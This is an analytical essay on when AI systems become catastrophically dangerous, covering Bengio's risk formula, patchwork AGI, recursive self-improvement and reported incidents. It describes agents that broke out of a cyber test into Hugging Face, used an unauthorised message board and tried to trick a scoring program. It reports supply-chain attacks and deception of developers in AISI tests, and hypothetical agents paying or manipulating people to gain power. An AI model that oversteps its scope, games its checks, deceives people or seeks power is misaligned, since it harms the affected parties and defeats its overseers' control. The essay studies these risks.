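Bengio calls specialised systems "much safer by nature" in the same post, which seems odd if they can help people cause a catastrophe. In another answer, he goes further and says that existing systems that are neither superhuman nor general-purpose "are already safe", though not always fair or accurate. He wrote this more than a year after the experiment with the drug-discovery model.

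He thinks we are unlikely to lose control of specialised systems because they lack a big-picture understanding of the world, people and society. That reason doesn't apply to people misusing these systems, which resolves most of the tension between his claims.

Escaping human control and being useful for misuse require different abilities. To escape, a system would probably have to recognise that people could stop it, predict what they would do and find a way around them, all of which requires some understanding of matters outside its speciality. A genome model, like a chess program, contains no information about its computer's off switch. To be useful for misuse, the model only has to supply something that a malicious person lacks, and the person can do the rest of the thinking.

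| System | Risk of loss of control | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Go program | Very low | Very low |
| Drug-design model | Very low | Real, but limited by the work of making and delivering a poison |
| Genome-design model | Very low | Limited today, potentially very large |
| Highly capable general-purpose agent | Potentially large | Potentially large |

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues said more cautiously that narrow agents might be safe to operate if the risk of losing control of them is small enough. They also suggested restricting each agent's actions to its own domain. A system that drives a car could then steer and brake but not send messages.

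A lack of general understanding can make misuse harder to prevent. A chatbot can refuse to help with a weapon because it can understand the request, but a genome model just takes in one sequence and returns another, which may not reveal what the user wants it for. Chan and colleagues report that the techniques developers use to make general-purpose models behave well transfer poorly to biological ones. Much of the protection has to come from outside the model, such as from controls on who can use it and from the companies that make DNA.

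So "much safer by nature" reasonably describes a specialised system that could do little harm in anybody's hands, such as one that reads X-rays, but it is misleading for a system whose one ability is what someone still needs to build a weapon. Bengio's other claim, that existing specialised systems "are already safe", was too strong even in 2023.

### Is a specialised system superdangerous?

Under Bengio's definition, a genome-design model is not superdangerous, because it isn't superhuman. It may outperform people at proposing working genomes, but that is not a vast array of tasks. Counting each gene it can redesign as a separate task seems no different from splitting chess into many tasks, because the tasks would hardly be varied.

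A genome model also fits badly with the part of the definition about goals. A chatbot given the goal of causing a pandemic could at least work out some steps towards one, but a genome model couldn't do anything with that goal. Someone or something else would have to choose a target, judge the results, obtain the materials and carry out the plan. That person or system would supply much of the intelligence, so the danger wouldn't come from the model alone.

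It is more natural to call the person and the model together a threat. Sotos pictures a human with a savant as a single central system that is at least as good as a person in every domain and better than people in one or two. This combination still isn't superhuman in Bengio's sense, which requires outperforming people across a vast array of tasks. If it could cause a catastrophe, a threat requires neither a general AI system nor a superhuman one.

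But the person in this combination has general intelligence. The argument shows that a narrow AI system can contribute to a catastrophe when a human supplies the generality, but it doesn't show that an equally narrow system could do so without such a person.

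## Danger from agents that lack some human abilities

An AI agent that pursues a catastrophic goal on its own has no human partner to make up for its weaknesses. Suppose it writes excellent software and negotiates well but can't pick up a screwdriver and is worse than almost any adult at thousands of other physical tasks. Bengio thinks such an agent could still be catastrophically dangerous, because it could get people to do the physical work.

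More generally, an agent might be able to obtain whatever it lacks. The argument goes like this:

1. A catastrophe requires certain abilities, and an agent has some of them but not others.
2. The agent can obtain the missing abilities from people, from other AI systems or by helping to build a more capable AI.
3. It already has the abilities it needs for doing this.
4. Nobody stops it in time.
5. Therefore, an agent can cause a catastrophe even if it is worse than humans at many things.

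Human leaders already rely on other people for abilities they lack. A head of state may be unable to fly a plane, break a code or build a rifle, but can still start a war because other people do these things. Unlike an AI agent, however, a head of state starts out with an army and a treasury.

The third premise is easy to overlook. A tourist in Paris who speaks no French can hire an interpreter, but only if they can find one, agree on a price and notice if the interpreter is incompetent. A tourist who could do none of this would be stuck, whatever their other skills.

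### Which gaps matter

An AI can be dangerous while still lacking many human abilities. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note that models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". They expect this unevenness to continue, so that AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes. A government that waits to respond until AI can do everything a person can might therefore respond far too late.

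They recommend that governments watch three abilities instead of a threshold for AGI: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Like OpenAI's capability thresholds, this approach ignores how broad a system's abilities are, which seems sensible. But the list covers different kinds of danger. Expert virology matters largely because terrorists could use it, while autonomous research matters because it could produce systems that nobody controls. The list also leaves out persuasion and long-term planning, which an agent acting alone would probably need. It is a good list of things to worry about, but an agent with only one of these abilities may not be much of a threat by itself.

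Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, goes further and claims that an AI is dangerous if it is "superior to humans in a few strategic domains". He says this in a single sentence, without naming the domains or arguing for the claim. Most of his paper is about a different claim, that humans aren't generally intelligent. By his definition, an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can. People can't work out a password from the sound of typing, for example, but specialised programs can.

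This gives his sentence some indirect support. If humans lack complete generality and still dominate every other species, complete generality can't be necessary for threatening others. But humans are better than gorillas at a great many things, so the comparison doesn't show whether being better at only a few would be enough.

To be dangerous, an AI agent might need to be superior in only a few domains, but it would also need to be reasonably competent in others. The best lock-picker in the world might never steal anything if he keeps forgetting which house to rob. He needs an adequate memory, though not a superhuman one.

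### Paying or manipulating people

Bengio imagines an AI that has mastered language but not robotics, so it can act outside the computer only through people. It could pay them or persuade them. He adds that some people are very suggestible and believe conspiracy theories with far more conviction than the evidence justifies. The AI would only have to persuade enough people to do the work.

Paying is probably the easier of the two. A person can already rent a warehouse, have equipment delivered and hire an electrician to connect it, all by email. The electrician doesn't need to know what the equipment is for. An agent with money and an email account could do much the same, even if it couldn't do any physical work itself.

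The agent would still have to know what to ask for and be able to judge the work. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices often couldn't tell when an AI model had given them a wrong answer. An agent that knew little about wiring might similarly fail to notice an electrician's mistakes.

People can also refuse to help an agent, or call the police. Suppose an agent asks strangers, one at a time, for help with something plainly criminal, and 1 in 1,000 agrees while 10 in 1,000 report the request. The chance that the agent finds a helper before anybody reports it is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. If the request looks like an ordinary delivery job, 500 in 1,000 might agree and only 1 might report it, which raises the chance to 500 ÷ 501, or 99.8%.

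People can easily fill a gap in an agent's abilities when the job looks innocent. Filling the gap is harder when the job requires rare expertise, because there are few experts to ask and they usually understand what they are making. An agent could divide the work so that no single expert saw the whole, but it would have to understand the work well enough to divide it. The experiments on AI persuasion don't settle how well this would work, since they tested only political opinions and small donations.

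An AI that relies on people and wants to survive also has reason to avoid some kinds of catastrophe. If it killed everyone, nobody would run the power stations, and its computers would soon stop. It could still help destroy democracy in many countries, because that would leave alive the people it needs. In 2024, Bengio argued that a self-preserving AI that could do physical work with robots would no longer need humans, and would have a clear incentive to get rid of them so that they couldn't switch it off. An agent that didn't care about its own survival would not be limited by its reliance on people.

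Hendrycks and colleagues describe an agent that gets around its lack of a body by hacking humanoid robots. They say the robots are still rudimentary, so people would have to make progress in robotics before this plan could work.

### Combining with other systems

An agent could also get help from other AI systems. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that general ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which is general. They call this patchwork AGI. One of their examples is a report on a company's finances:

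1. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to find market news and the company's filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

None of the four could do the whole analysis, but together they can.

Tomašev and colleagues expect costs to encourage groups of specialised agents, because a cheap specialised agent is often good enough and the best general model is too expensive for most jobs. Developers have also written standard protocols that let agents communicate and use each other's tools. Agents can exchange information much faster than people, and they may be copies of one model, which could make it easier for them to work together. Eventually an agent might buy a skill from another agent, perhaps without a central coordinator.

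If a group of agents gains abilities that none of its members has, tests of individual models could miss them. A better coordinating program, for example, could suddenly let the group do far more without any change to its members. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that none of their members can solve alone.

The patchwork AGI proposal is a hypothesis about the future, and it depends on how easy it is to find, connect to and rely on other agents. Tomašev and colleagues compare AI with electricity, which made businesses much more productive only after they reorganised around it. If using agents remains difficult and expensive, patchwork AGI will take longer to appear.

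An agent with a catastrophic goal might also struggle to get help from other agents, which wouldn't necessarily share that goal. Agent D might analyse a spreadsheet for anyone but refuse to attack a hospital, and its owner might keep a record of the request. Buying skills from AI systems, like hiring people, would therefore work best for jobs that look harmless.

A patchwork is still general as a group, even though none of its members needs to be. Somebody or something also has to divide the problem, choose the agents and notice when the pieces don't fit together, which takes a fairly broad understanding. If people did some of the specialised or physical work, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the group as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, as long as the AI agents set the objectives and coordinated everything.

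### Building a more capable successor

An agent that was good at AI research could help build a system with the abilities it lacked. For this reason, Bengio argued in 2024 that matching the best humans at AI research would be enough to make an AI an existential danger. Once a company had trained one such system, it could greatly expand its research workforce by running hundreds of thousands of copies without breaks. The copies could build a more capable AI, which could do still better research. He thinks this might lead from AGI to superintelligence within months.

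He applies the same reasoning to robotics. An AI with a robotics researcher's skills could speed up progress in robotics even without a body. AI research could therefore fill many gaps at once, rather than just one, as hiring an electrician does.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe something similar, which they call an intelligence recursion. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. In theory, that is the labour of a million researchers. They don't assume that progress would become a million times faster, but they point out that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

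This kind of research needs many chips. A rogue agent working in secret would have only those it could rent or steal, while an agent working openly for an AI company could use the company's. The company would probably want the missing abilities too, since a robot that can do housework would sell well. In that case the agent wouldn't have to plot to gain them, because its developers would already be working to add them.

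The successor might also have different goals. *Keep the Future Human* illustrates this problem for companies that plan to have each generation of AI align the next. It imagines a first-grader who looks after a fern because its fronds are pleasant. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who does the same for a third-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors, but the company is unlikely to end up doing what the fern wants. An agent with a catastrophic goal would have the same problem. Its successor might still be dangerous, though not necessarily in a way that served the original agent's goal.

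### How strong is the feedback loop?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic calculation, it happens if:

Return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

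Each factor is an elasticity, which means the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another:

- The return to research is how much algorithms improve when research effort increases. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because both have been roughly tripling each year.
- The effect of AI on research is how much effective research effort increases when AI becomes more capable. This is the hardest factor to measure.
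- The effect of algorithms on AI is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They use an estimate of about 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of models' overall ability.

The middle factor therefore has to be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means a one-point rise in the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by around 9% since coding agents appeared.

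At 9%, the three factors multiply to about 0.59. If research effort rises by 1%, the resulting better AI eventually adds about another 0.59%, which leads to another 0.34%, and so on, until the total levels off at about 2.4%. If the product were greater than 1, each addition would be larger than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation. Much of the evidence about productivity comes from people's own estimates, which are 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and about 4 times in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites Favaro and Clark's finding that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though progress may not have risen as much. The effect seems to be growing, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the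 near future.

Bengio's argument doesn't strictly depend on the loop sustaining itself. Companies are still adding chips and staff, so AI could help them build much more capable successors even if the loop would eventually stop without those additions. But his timescale of months is much harder to defend if the loop is weak.

The idea that AI research can supply any missing ability has a more serious problem. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop of AI improving AI requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore improve very quickly at programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while remaining poor at running a factory or dealing with people, perhaps because it lacks the right data. Progress in narrow capabilities might eventually extend to broad ones,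 but Bengio's argument depends on this happening.

Even progress in AI research might come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost from $100 million to $55 million, but making it a million times as efficient still leaves the total just above $50 million. Experiments could be a similar bottleneck, since hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would get less done if most of them were waiting for computing time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

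### The weakest step

A plan to cause a catastrophe can have a bottleneck too. If it has ten necessary steps and each has an independent 90% chance of success, the plan works about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the agent has only a 10% chance at one of those steps, the plan works about 4% of the time. Perfecting the other nine steps would raise this only to 10%.

Small errors also add up over a long plan, even when no step is especially weak. *Keep the Future Human* points out that people regularly complete tasks with 20 steps, so they must be more reliable than we tend to think. An AI that is very good at some things and error-prone at others could easily do worse on such tasks than a less talented but steady person.

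This is a strong objection to the idea that a few outstanding skills are enough, but the 4% figure assumes that the agent works alone and gets one try. The table keeps the other nine steps at 90% and changes only how the agent handles the weak one.

| Approach to the weak step | Success at that step | Success of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 10% | 4% |
| Up to ten independent tries, with no penalty for failing | 65% | 25% |
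| Unlimited tries, with a 20% chance after each failure that someone stops the agent | 36% | 14% |
| Unlimited tries, with a 50% chance after each failure that someone stops the agent | 18% | 7% |
| An expert who succeeds 80% of the time | 80% | 31% |
| The same expert, if the agent has only a 50% chance of recruiting one | 40% | 15% |

Outside help can almost make up for an ability an agent lacks, but finding that help is another step that can fail. Retries help most when a failed attempt uses few resources and goes unnoticed. For example, an agent can repeatedly search its own copy of a program for security flaws more safely than it can repeatedly try to bribe the same official.

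Retries also help only if the attempts are fairly independent. The 10% might instead be the chance that the agent understands the problem. If it always succeeds when it understands and always fails when it doesn't, ten tries are no better than one.

An agent that is bad at one step of a plan, such as chemistry, might choose another plan that doesn't involve it. The objection is therefore strongest when every route to a catastrophe requires the same ability that the agent lacks. For example, killing everyone would surely require physical action somewhere, while disrupting banks in many countries might not.

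### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In his view, humans currently have this combination and AI systems do not. He would make developers strictly liable, and in some cases criminally liable, for harm caused by systems with all three. Developers could qualify for ordinary fault-based liability if one property was missing or guaranteed to be manageable.

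| Missing property | Example in *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|
| High intelligence | A trustworthy but limited personal assistant |
| High generality | A self-driving car |
| High autonomy | A highly capable general system that is largely unable to act independently |

The combination matters because a system with only part of it is limited in the harm it can do. A self-driving car can act without asking anyone, but it doesn't know that its owner could be bribed. A limited assistant might form a harmful plan and then carry it out badly. A capable system that only answers questions depends on somebody else to act on its answers. If Aguirre is right, an agent with a few superhuman skills and little else is not among the systems we should fear most.

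But the properties Aguirre describes come in degrees. An agent that can program, negotiate, plan and learn new subjects is highly general even if it can't fold a shirt. Most agents that could plausibly obtain what they lack would have Aguirre's combination of properties or come close to it. His view therefore counts heavily against Yampolskiy's claim about "a few" domains, but only slightly against Bengio's claim that an AI needn't surpass humans at everything.

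The three properties can also come from different systems. A general agent of modest ability might use a highly capable specialised program for hacking. Neither has all three properties alone, but together they might. A regulator who examined them separately could treat both too leniently. Aguirre's condition that a missing property be "guaranteed to be manageable" would help only if the guarantee covered everything people might connect to the system.

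### Capability is not power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that capability is not power. Power is the ability to change the world, which takes means as well as skill. For example, a hydrologist may understand a dam better than its operator does but have no access to the controls that open its gates.

The objection is to the second premise, that an agent can obtain what it lacks. An agent needs money before it can hire people, and access before it can use most computers. Intelligence doesn't guarantee either. Many brilliant people never become rich or influential, and societies have long experience of stopping clever criminals. Banks check identities, companies require two signatures for large payments, and generals need more than a well-written order before they act. Each of these obstacles gives people another chance to stop the agent. The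 comparison with a head of state also looks much weaker, because a head of state already has power.

One reply is that some capabilities can be used to gain power. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that North Korea, a poor and isolated country, has made billions of dollars from hacking and cryptocurrency theft. They suggest that an AI agent could use similar methods to pay for larger projects and copy itself to other data centres. But North Korea's hackers have a state to protect them from foreign police, whereas an AI agent would have to run on computers that people could reach.

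People may simply give power to AI agents, including ones that lack some human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues expect companies that refuse to rely on AI to lose to competitors that do. An AI might start by writing emails and end up managing whole departments and supply chains. Armed forces could come under the same pressure. Each decision might be reasonable because it would save time or money, but eventually people might be unable to switch off the AI without shutting down much of the economy.

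This reply keeps the distinction between capability and power. It also leaves people with more control than the first reply does, because they can decide which powers to give an agent. For example, a company can let an agent draft payments but not approve them. But competition may make such restrictions expensive, and an agent that starts with a large budget and a trusted position has much less power left to gain.

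Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is therefore a good reason not to infer danger from test scores alone, but it doesn't show that capable agents will remain powerless. For a particular agent, we have to ask what access it has and how hard it would be to get more.

### How much breadth does the argument need?

An agent can do without an ability that its plan doesn't require or that it can reliably get from elsewhere. The abilities it uses to obtain others are harder to do without. At a minimum, it would probably have to recognise what it lacks, communicate with whoever can supply it, pay or persuade them, judge the results and avoid being stopped. It doesn't have to be better than humans at all of these, but it can't remain very bad at any of them.

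| What the agent is good at | Could it obtain what it lacks? | Could it be a threat acting alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Go | No | No |
| Hacking | Hardly, though it might gain access to money and computers | Only if hacking is enough by itself |
| Hacking, planning, conversation and judging other people's work | Often, if it has money or can get it | Plausibly |
| Every cognitive task, but no physical ones | Usually, by hiring people or helping to develop robots | Yes, if it has enough access |

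The second row is a possible exception to the rule that one skill isn't enough. A program that could only break into power grids and spread wouldn't need to hire anyone. If many countries' grids were badly defended, it might cause a disaster before people could react. But engineers would disconnect equipment, repair systems and change their defences. To keep the power off for months, the program would probably have to understand what they were doing and adapt, which takes more than skill at breaking in.

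The third row describes an agent that is far from general. It might be unable to drive, cook, teach children or write a passable novel. Bengio is right that such weaknesses wouldn't necessarily make it safe. Yampolskiy may also be right that it needs to be superior in only a few domains to be dangerous, if it is competent in many others and has, or can get, enough power to use what it knows.

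## From a dangerous system to the probability of catastrophe

We can't tell how likely a catastrophe is just from knowing that a system is superdangerous. Safety engineers use the word "hazard" similarly, for a potential source of harm. Chin treats an AI model's dangerous capabilities as hazards and separates them from events and consequences. A model's ability to help make biological weapons is a hazard, the release of such a weapon is an event, and mass injury and death are the consequences.

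The probability of a catastrophe also depends on how likely it is that somebody will build a dangerous system, that it will get a harmful goal and that our defences will fail.

### Bengio's poll

In his FAQ, Bengio divides the problem in roughly this way. He asks readers to give probabilities for four statements, assuming that society makes no relevant change to its regulations. The values in the last column are only for illustration.

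| Statement | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford | PA | 0.5 |
| B. If A is true, someone will intentionally give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if achieved | PB | 0.9 |
| C. If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned | PC | 0.5 |
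| D. If A is true and B or C happens, existing defensive measures will protect us from catastrophe | PD | 0.6 |

Bengio dated the post 24 June 2023, so the ten years in statement A end in June 2033. His formula for the risk is:

Risk = PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

With the example values, the probability that neither B nor C happens is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the probability that at least one of them happens is 0.95. The defences fail with probability 0.4. The risk is therefore 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.19.

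This is close to Bengio's view at the time. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes him in 2023 as putting the probability of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. The match is not evidence for either number, because other inputs that look reasonable give very different results.

For example, suppose somebody is convinced that superhuman systems will be superdangerous and that our defences would almost certainly fail against one with a catastrophic goal (PD = 0.1). But they think such goals will be rare (PB = 0.01 and PC = 0.02). If PA is still 0.5, they would put the risk at only about 1.3%. Someone with much more faith in our defences (PD = 0.6) could put it at 19%, as in the first example, because they expect harmful goals to be common.

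### What the formula assumes

Bengio calls the formula approximate, and one reason is that it treats B and C as independent once A is true. They probably aren't independent, because if companies sell superhuman systems to anybody with a credit card, both malicious and careless instructions become more likely.

In the first example, how B and C are related hardly matters. B alone has a probability of 0.9, so the probability that B or C happens is between 0.9 and 1, and the risk is between 0.18 and 0.20. If PB and PC were both 0.5, the relationship would matter more, because the risk could be anything from 0.10 to 0.20.

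Statement A is also about superhuman systems, even though the sceptic in the FAQ is arguing about superdangerous ones. A system that outperformed people at thousands of harmless tasks would make A true. The poll has no question about whether the system has dangerous abilities, so people have to account for that in PD, because defences easily hold against a system that could do little harm. Two people might both answer 0.9 for PD, one because she trusts the police and security engineers, the other because he expects the first superhuman systems to be poor hackers.

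The formula doesn't cover every way AI could cause a catastrophe. It leaves out specialised systems, as well as superhuman systems that only the largest companies can afford.

Bengio suggests giving the poll to a group of experts, calculating the risk from each expert's answers, and averaging those risks. Averaging the answers first can give a different result. Suppose two experts are both certain that B or C will happen. One puts PA at 0.9 and PD at 0.1, which gives a risk of 0.81, and the other puts PA at 0.1 and PD at 0.9, which gives 0.01. The average risk is 0.41. Averaging their answers first would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which understates the risk because it doesn't account for the first expert being pessimistic about both A and D.

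### Would restricting access cut the risk a thousandfold?

Beside the formula, Bengio writes that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability "by almost as much". Whether this is true depends on how many people would have misused the system.

Suppose n people have access and each has a probability q of giving the system a catastrophic goal, independently of the others. Then:

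PB = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a million and ten million people have access, we should expect about ten catastrophic instructions, and PB is 0.99995. If only ten thousand people have access, the expected number falls to 0.01 and PB is about 0.01. The number of users has fallen a thousandfold but PB only a hundredfold, because the first tenfold cut, from ten expected instructions to one, reduces PB only from almost 1 to 0.63.

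The effect on the whole risk can be much smaller than that, or larger. The table keeps PA at 0.5, and the first two rows keep PD at 0.6.

| Assumption | Risk with ten million users | Risk with ten thousand users | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC stays at 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | About 2-fold |
| PC starts at 0.5 and falls with the number of users | 0.20 | 0.002 | About 94-fold |
| C never happens, and each catastrophic instruction has a 1% chance of getting past our defences | 0.048 | 0.00005 | About 950-fold |

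In the first row, the restriction has little effect because a handful of careless developers could still create a misaligned system. The last row supports Bengio's remark. PB still falls only a hundredfold, but our defences also have fewer attacks to stop. They must stop about ten with ten million users, but probably none with ten thousand. PD therefore also depends on the number of users, although it looks like a separate quantity in the formula.

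So Bengio is roughly right if our defences would stop most attempts, or if catastrophic instructions were already unlikely before the restriction. He is wrong if a single attempt is likely to succeed and many would have been made without the restriction. The calculation also assumes that the people who lose access are no more or less dangerous than those who keep it. Good vetting could reduce the risk by more than the calculation suggests, but a restriction that malicious people get around by stealing the software would reduce it by less.

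### Where catastrophic goals could come from

A person could give a system a catastrophic goal on purpose. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio lists causes of human violence, including anger about injustice, hatred rooted in racism or conspiracy theories, and psychotic episodes. He thinks people driven to violence in these ways have not caused a catastrophe because they are fairly rare and seldom have the means. A superdangerous system that took instructions in ordinary language would give them the means.

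A system could also develop a harmful goal by itself, as a step toward a harmless one. Suppose the small firm's invoicing agent becomes far more capable. It can't collect payments while it is switched off, so staying on would help it do its job, as would getting more computers and passwords. The agent could pursue these instrumental goals without a survival instinct. In Bengio's more drastic example, people ask an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus to kill much of humanity because humans are the main obstacle and nobody defined harm clearly enough.

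Another of his examples is wireheading, in which a system finds a way to get its reward without doing what people wanted. The goal of continuing to receive the reward could then influence its behaviour more than any rule against harming people.

These two sources of harmful goals require different precautions. Vetting users might keep out most people who want to cause a catastrophe but wouldn't stop an honest bookkeeper from giving an ordinary instruction that leads to a harmful subgoal. There are far more ordinary instructions than malicious ones, so PC could be high even if each instruction is very unlikely to go wrong.

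Bengio agrees that a system able to cause harm won't necessarily do so, but argues that nobody yet knows how to align such systems well enough, and that a slight misalignment could matter more as a system becomes more powerful than the people around it. This is a good argument for caution, but we can't work out PC from it.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In 2023, Bengio supported his account of subgoals mostly with thought experiments and analogies. There is now direct evidence of AI agents pursuing harmful subgoals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents got out of a cybersecurity test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They also took over parts of OpenAI's research systems. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and they ran with fewer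 safeguards than OpenAI's products.

The agents' task was to break into particular pieces of software and retrieve a hidden answer from each. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods.

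For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarises the findings in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used a message board they had set up without permission. They found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, but mistakenly believed the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

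According to OpenAI, its version of the scoring program didn't make the check the agents were guarding against, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The incident supports part of Bengio's account. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which is very close to the subgoal of acquiring power. There is less evidence of self-preservation. Greenblatt reports that some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gain information for the others. Agents that cared about continuing to run would presumably have been reluctant to do this. In Fortune, Bengio cites experiments in which AI systems sometimes chose to let a person die to preserve the goals they had been given, but the only alternative the systems had was to give up those goals.

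A team at OpenAI noticed in late May that agents were using a message board, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about this. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests and isolated the research model.

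OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This may be true, but the METR investigation did not cover how well the safeguards work, so it does not independently support the claim.

Stuart Russell called events like this one "significant loss of control", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. It was certainly a loss of control, since the agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for days and nobody stopped them, but it was temporary because people could stop them once they noticed. A more capable group of agents might be harder to notice, or might copy itself elsewhere before anyone noticed. Both possibilities are among Bengio's reasons for doubting that we could always unplug a dangerous AI.

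### The AI Security Institute's findings

AISI had an incident of its own in July, while comparing two simulated networks on which it had tested seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access, and some tried to deceive real people outside the test. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI's explanation that the deception was a "by-product of pursuing the task". Very hard tasks seem to encourage such behaviour but don't fully explain it, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

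The software developer Simon Willison was not surprised that the agents attacked real targets, because AISI had connected them to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. He has a point, since such an incident is less likely in ordinary use, where those filters are on. But filters limit what a model can do, and their absence doesn't explain why the model tried to deceive anyone.

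In September, AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI had classified as Critical in cybersecurity. This time the whole internet was simulated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed a supply-chain attack, meaning that it tampered with software that other people would go on to use:

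| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

These attacks were outside the scope of the task. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews in comments. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say explicitly that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

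OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI reports that Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time on difficult or impossible tasks, and that Astra never did. OpenAI designed that test after the Hugging Face incident, so it may have trained Astra to avoid that kind of behaviour without removing the tendency in other situations. We can't tell from a single test how often a model will misbehave.

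The AISI figures aren't estimates of PC either. AISI had switched off Astra's cybersecurity filters, and it says the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. A model might be more willing to attack if it treats the targets as fake, or less willing if it treats the situation as a test. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

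### Harm without a catastrophic goal

As far as anyone knows, none of these agents had a catastrophic goal. Their goal was to do well on a test, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Neither the damage nor its limited extent shows whether the agents were superdangerous.

The agents' success at breaking into a company is evidence that they could hack, but it doesn't show that they could threaten humanity. The limited damage doesn't rule this out either, because they had no reason to try.

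The incidents don't make statement C true either, since tricking a scoring program wouldn't be catastrophic even if it worked. But they should raise our estimate of PC, because they show that agents can develop harmful subgoals that their tasks don't call for. They should also lower our estimate of PD somewhat, because a leading AI company took days to notice what its agents were doing.

Amodei drew a more alarming conclusion in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. He wrote that a more capable swarm behaving in a similar way could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike Bengio, who imagines a system with the same abilities but worse goals, Amodei keeps the agents' behaviour the same and imagines them with greater abilities. If he is right,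 a system could do enormous damage without anyone, human or AI, having a catastrophic goal. But his timescale is a prediction, and for much of the time the defenders didn't know the July agents were there.

### Would other AI systems protect us?

Besides individual people, a rogue AI would have to overcome companies, armies, police forces and other AI systems, many of which might be about as capable as it was. People who make this objection think arguments like Bengio's show only that a rogue superhuman AI could defeat the society of 2023. They argue that by the time anyone can build such an AI, its opponents will have superhuman systems too.

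If this is right, the poll probably overstates the risk. Statement D refers to "existing defensive measures", so anyone who reads this literally will ignore defences that people build with AI in the meantime.

Bengio agrees that safe AI systems could help, for example by detecting new pathogens, tracking fraud and improving cybersecurity. But he says we would first need to know how to make them safe, and he wouldn't rely on them alone. His main reply is that a sudden algorithmic improvement could put one system far ahead of all the others, which is the scenario that worries him most. The people in charge of that system would have "something like dynamite in their hands". He would want a committee, not one person, to decide what to ask such a system in its first tests.

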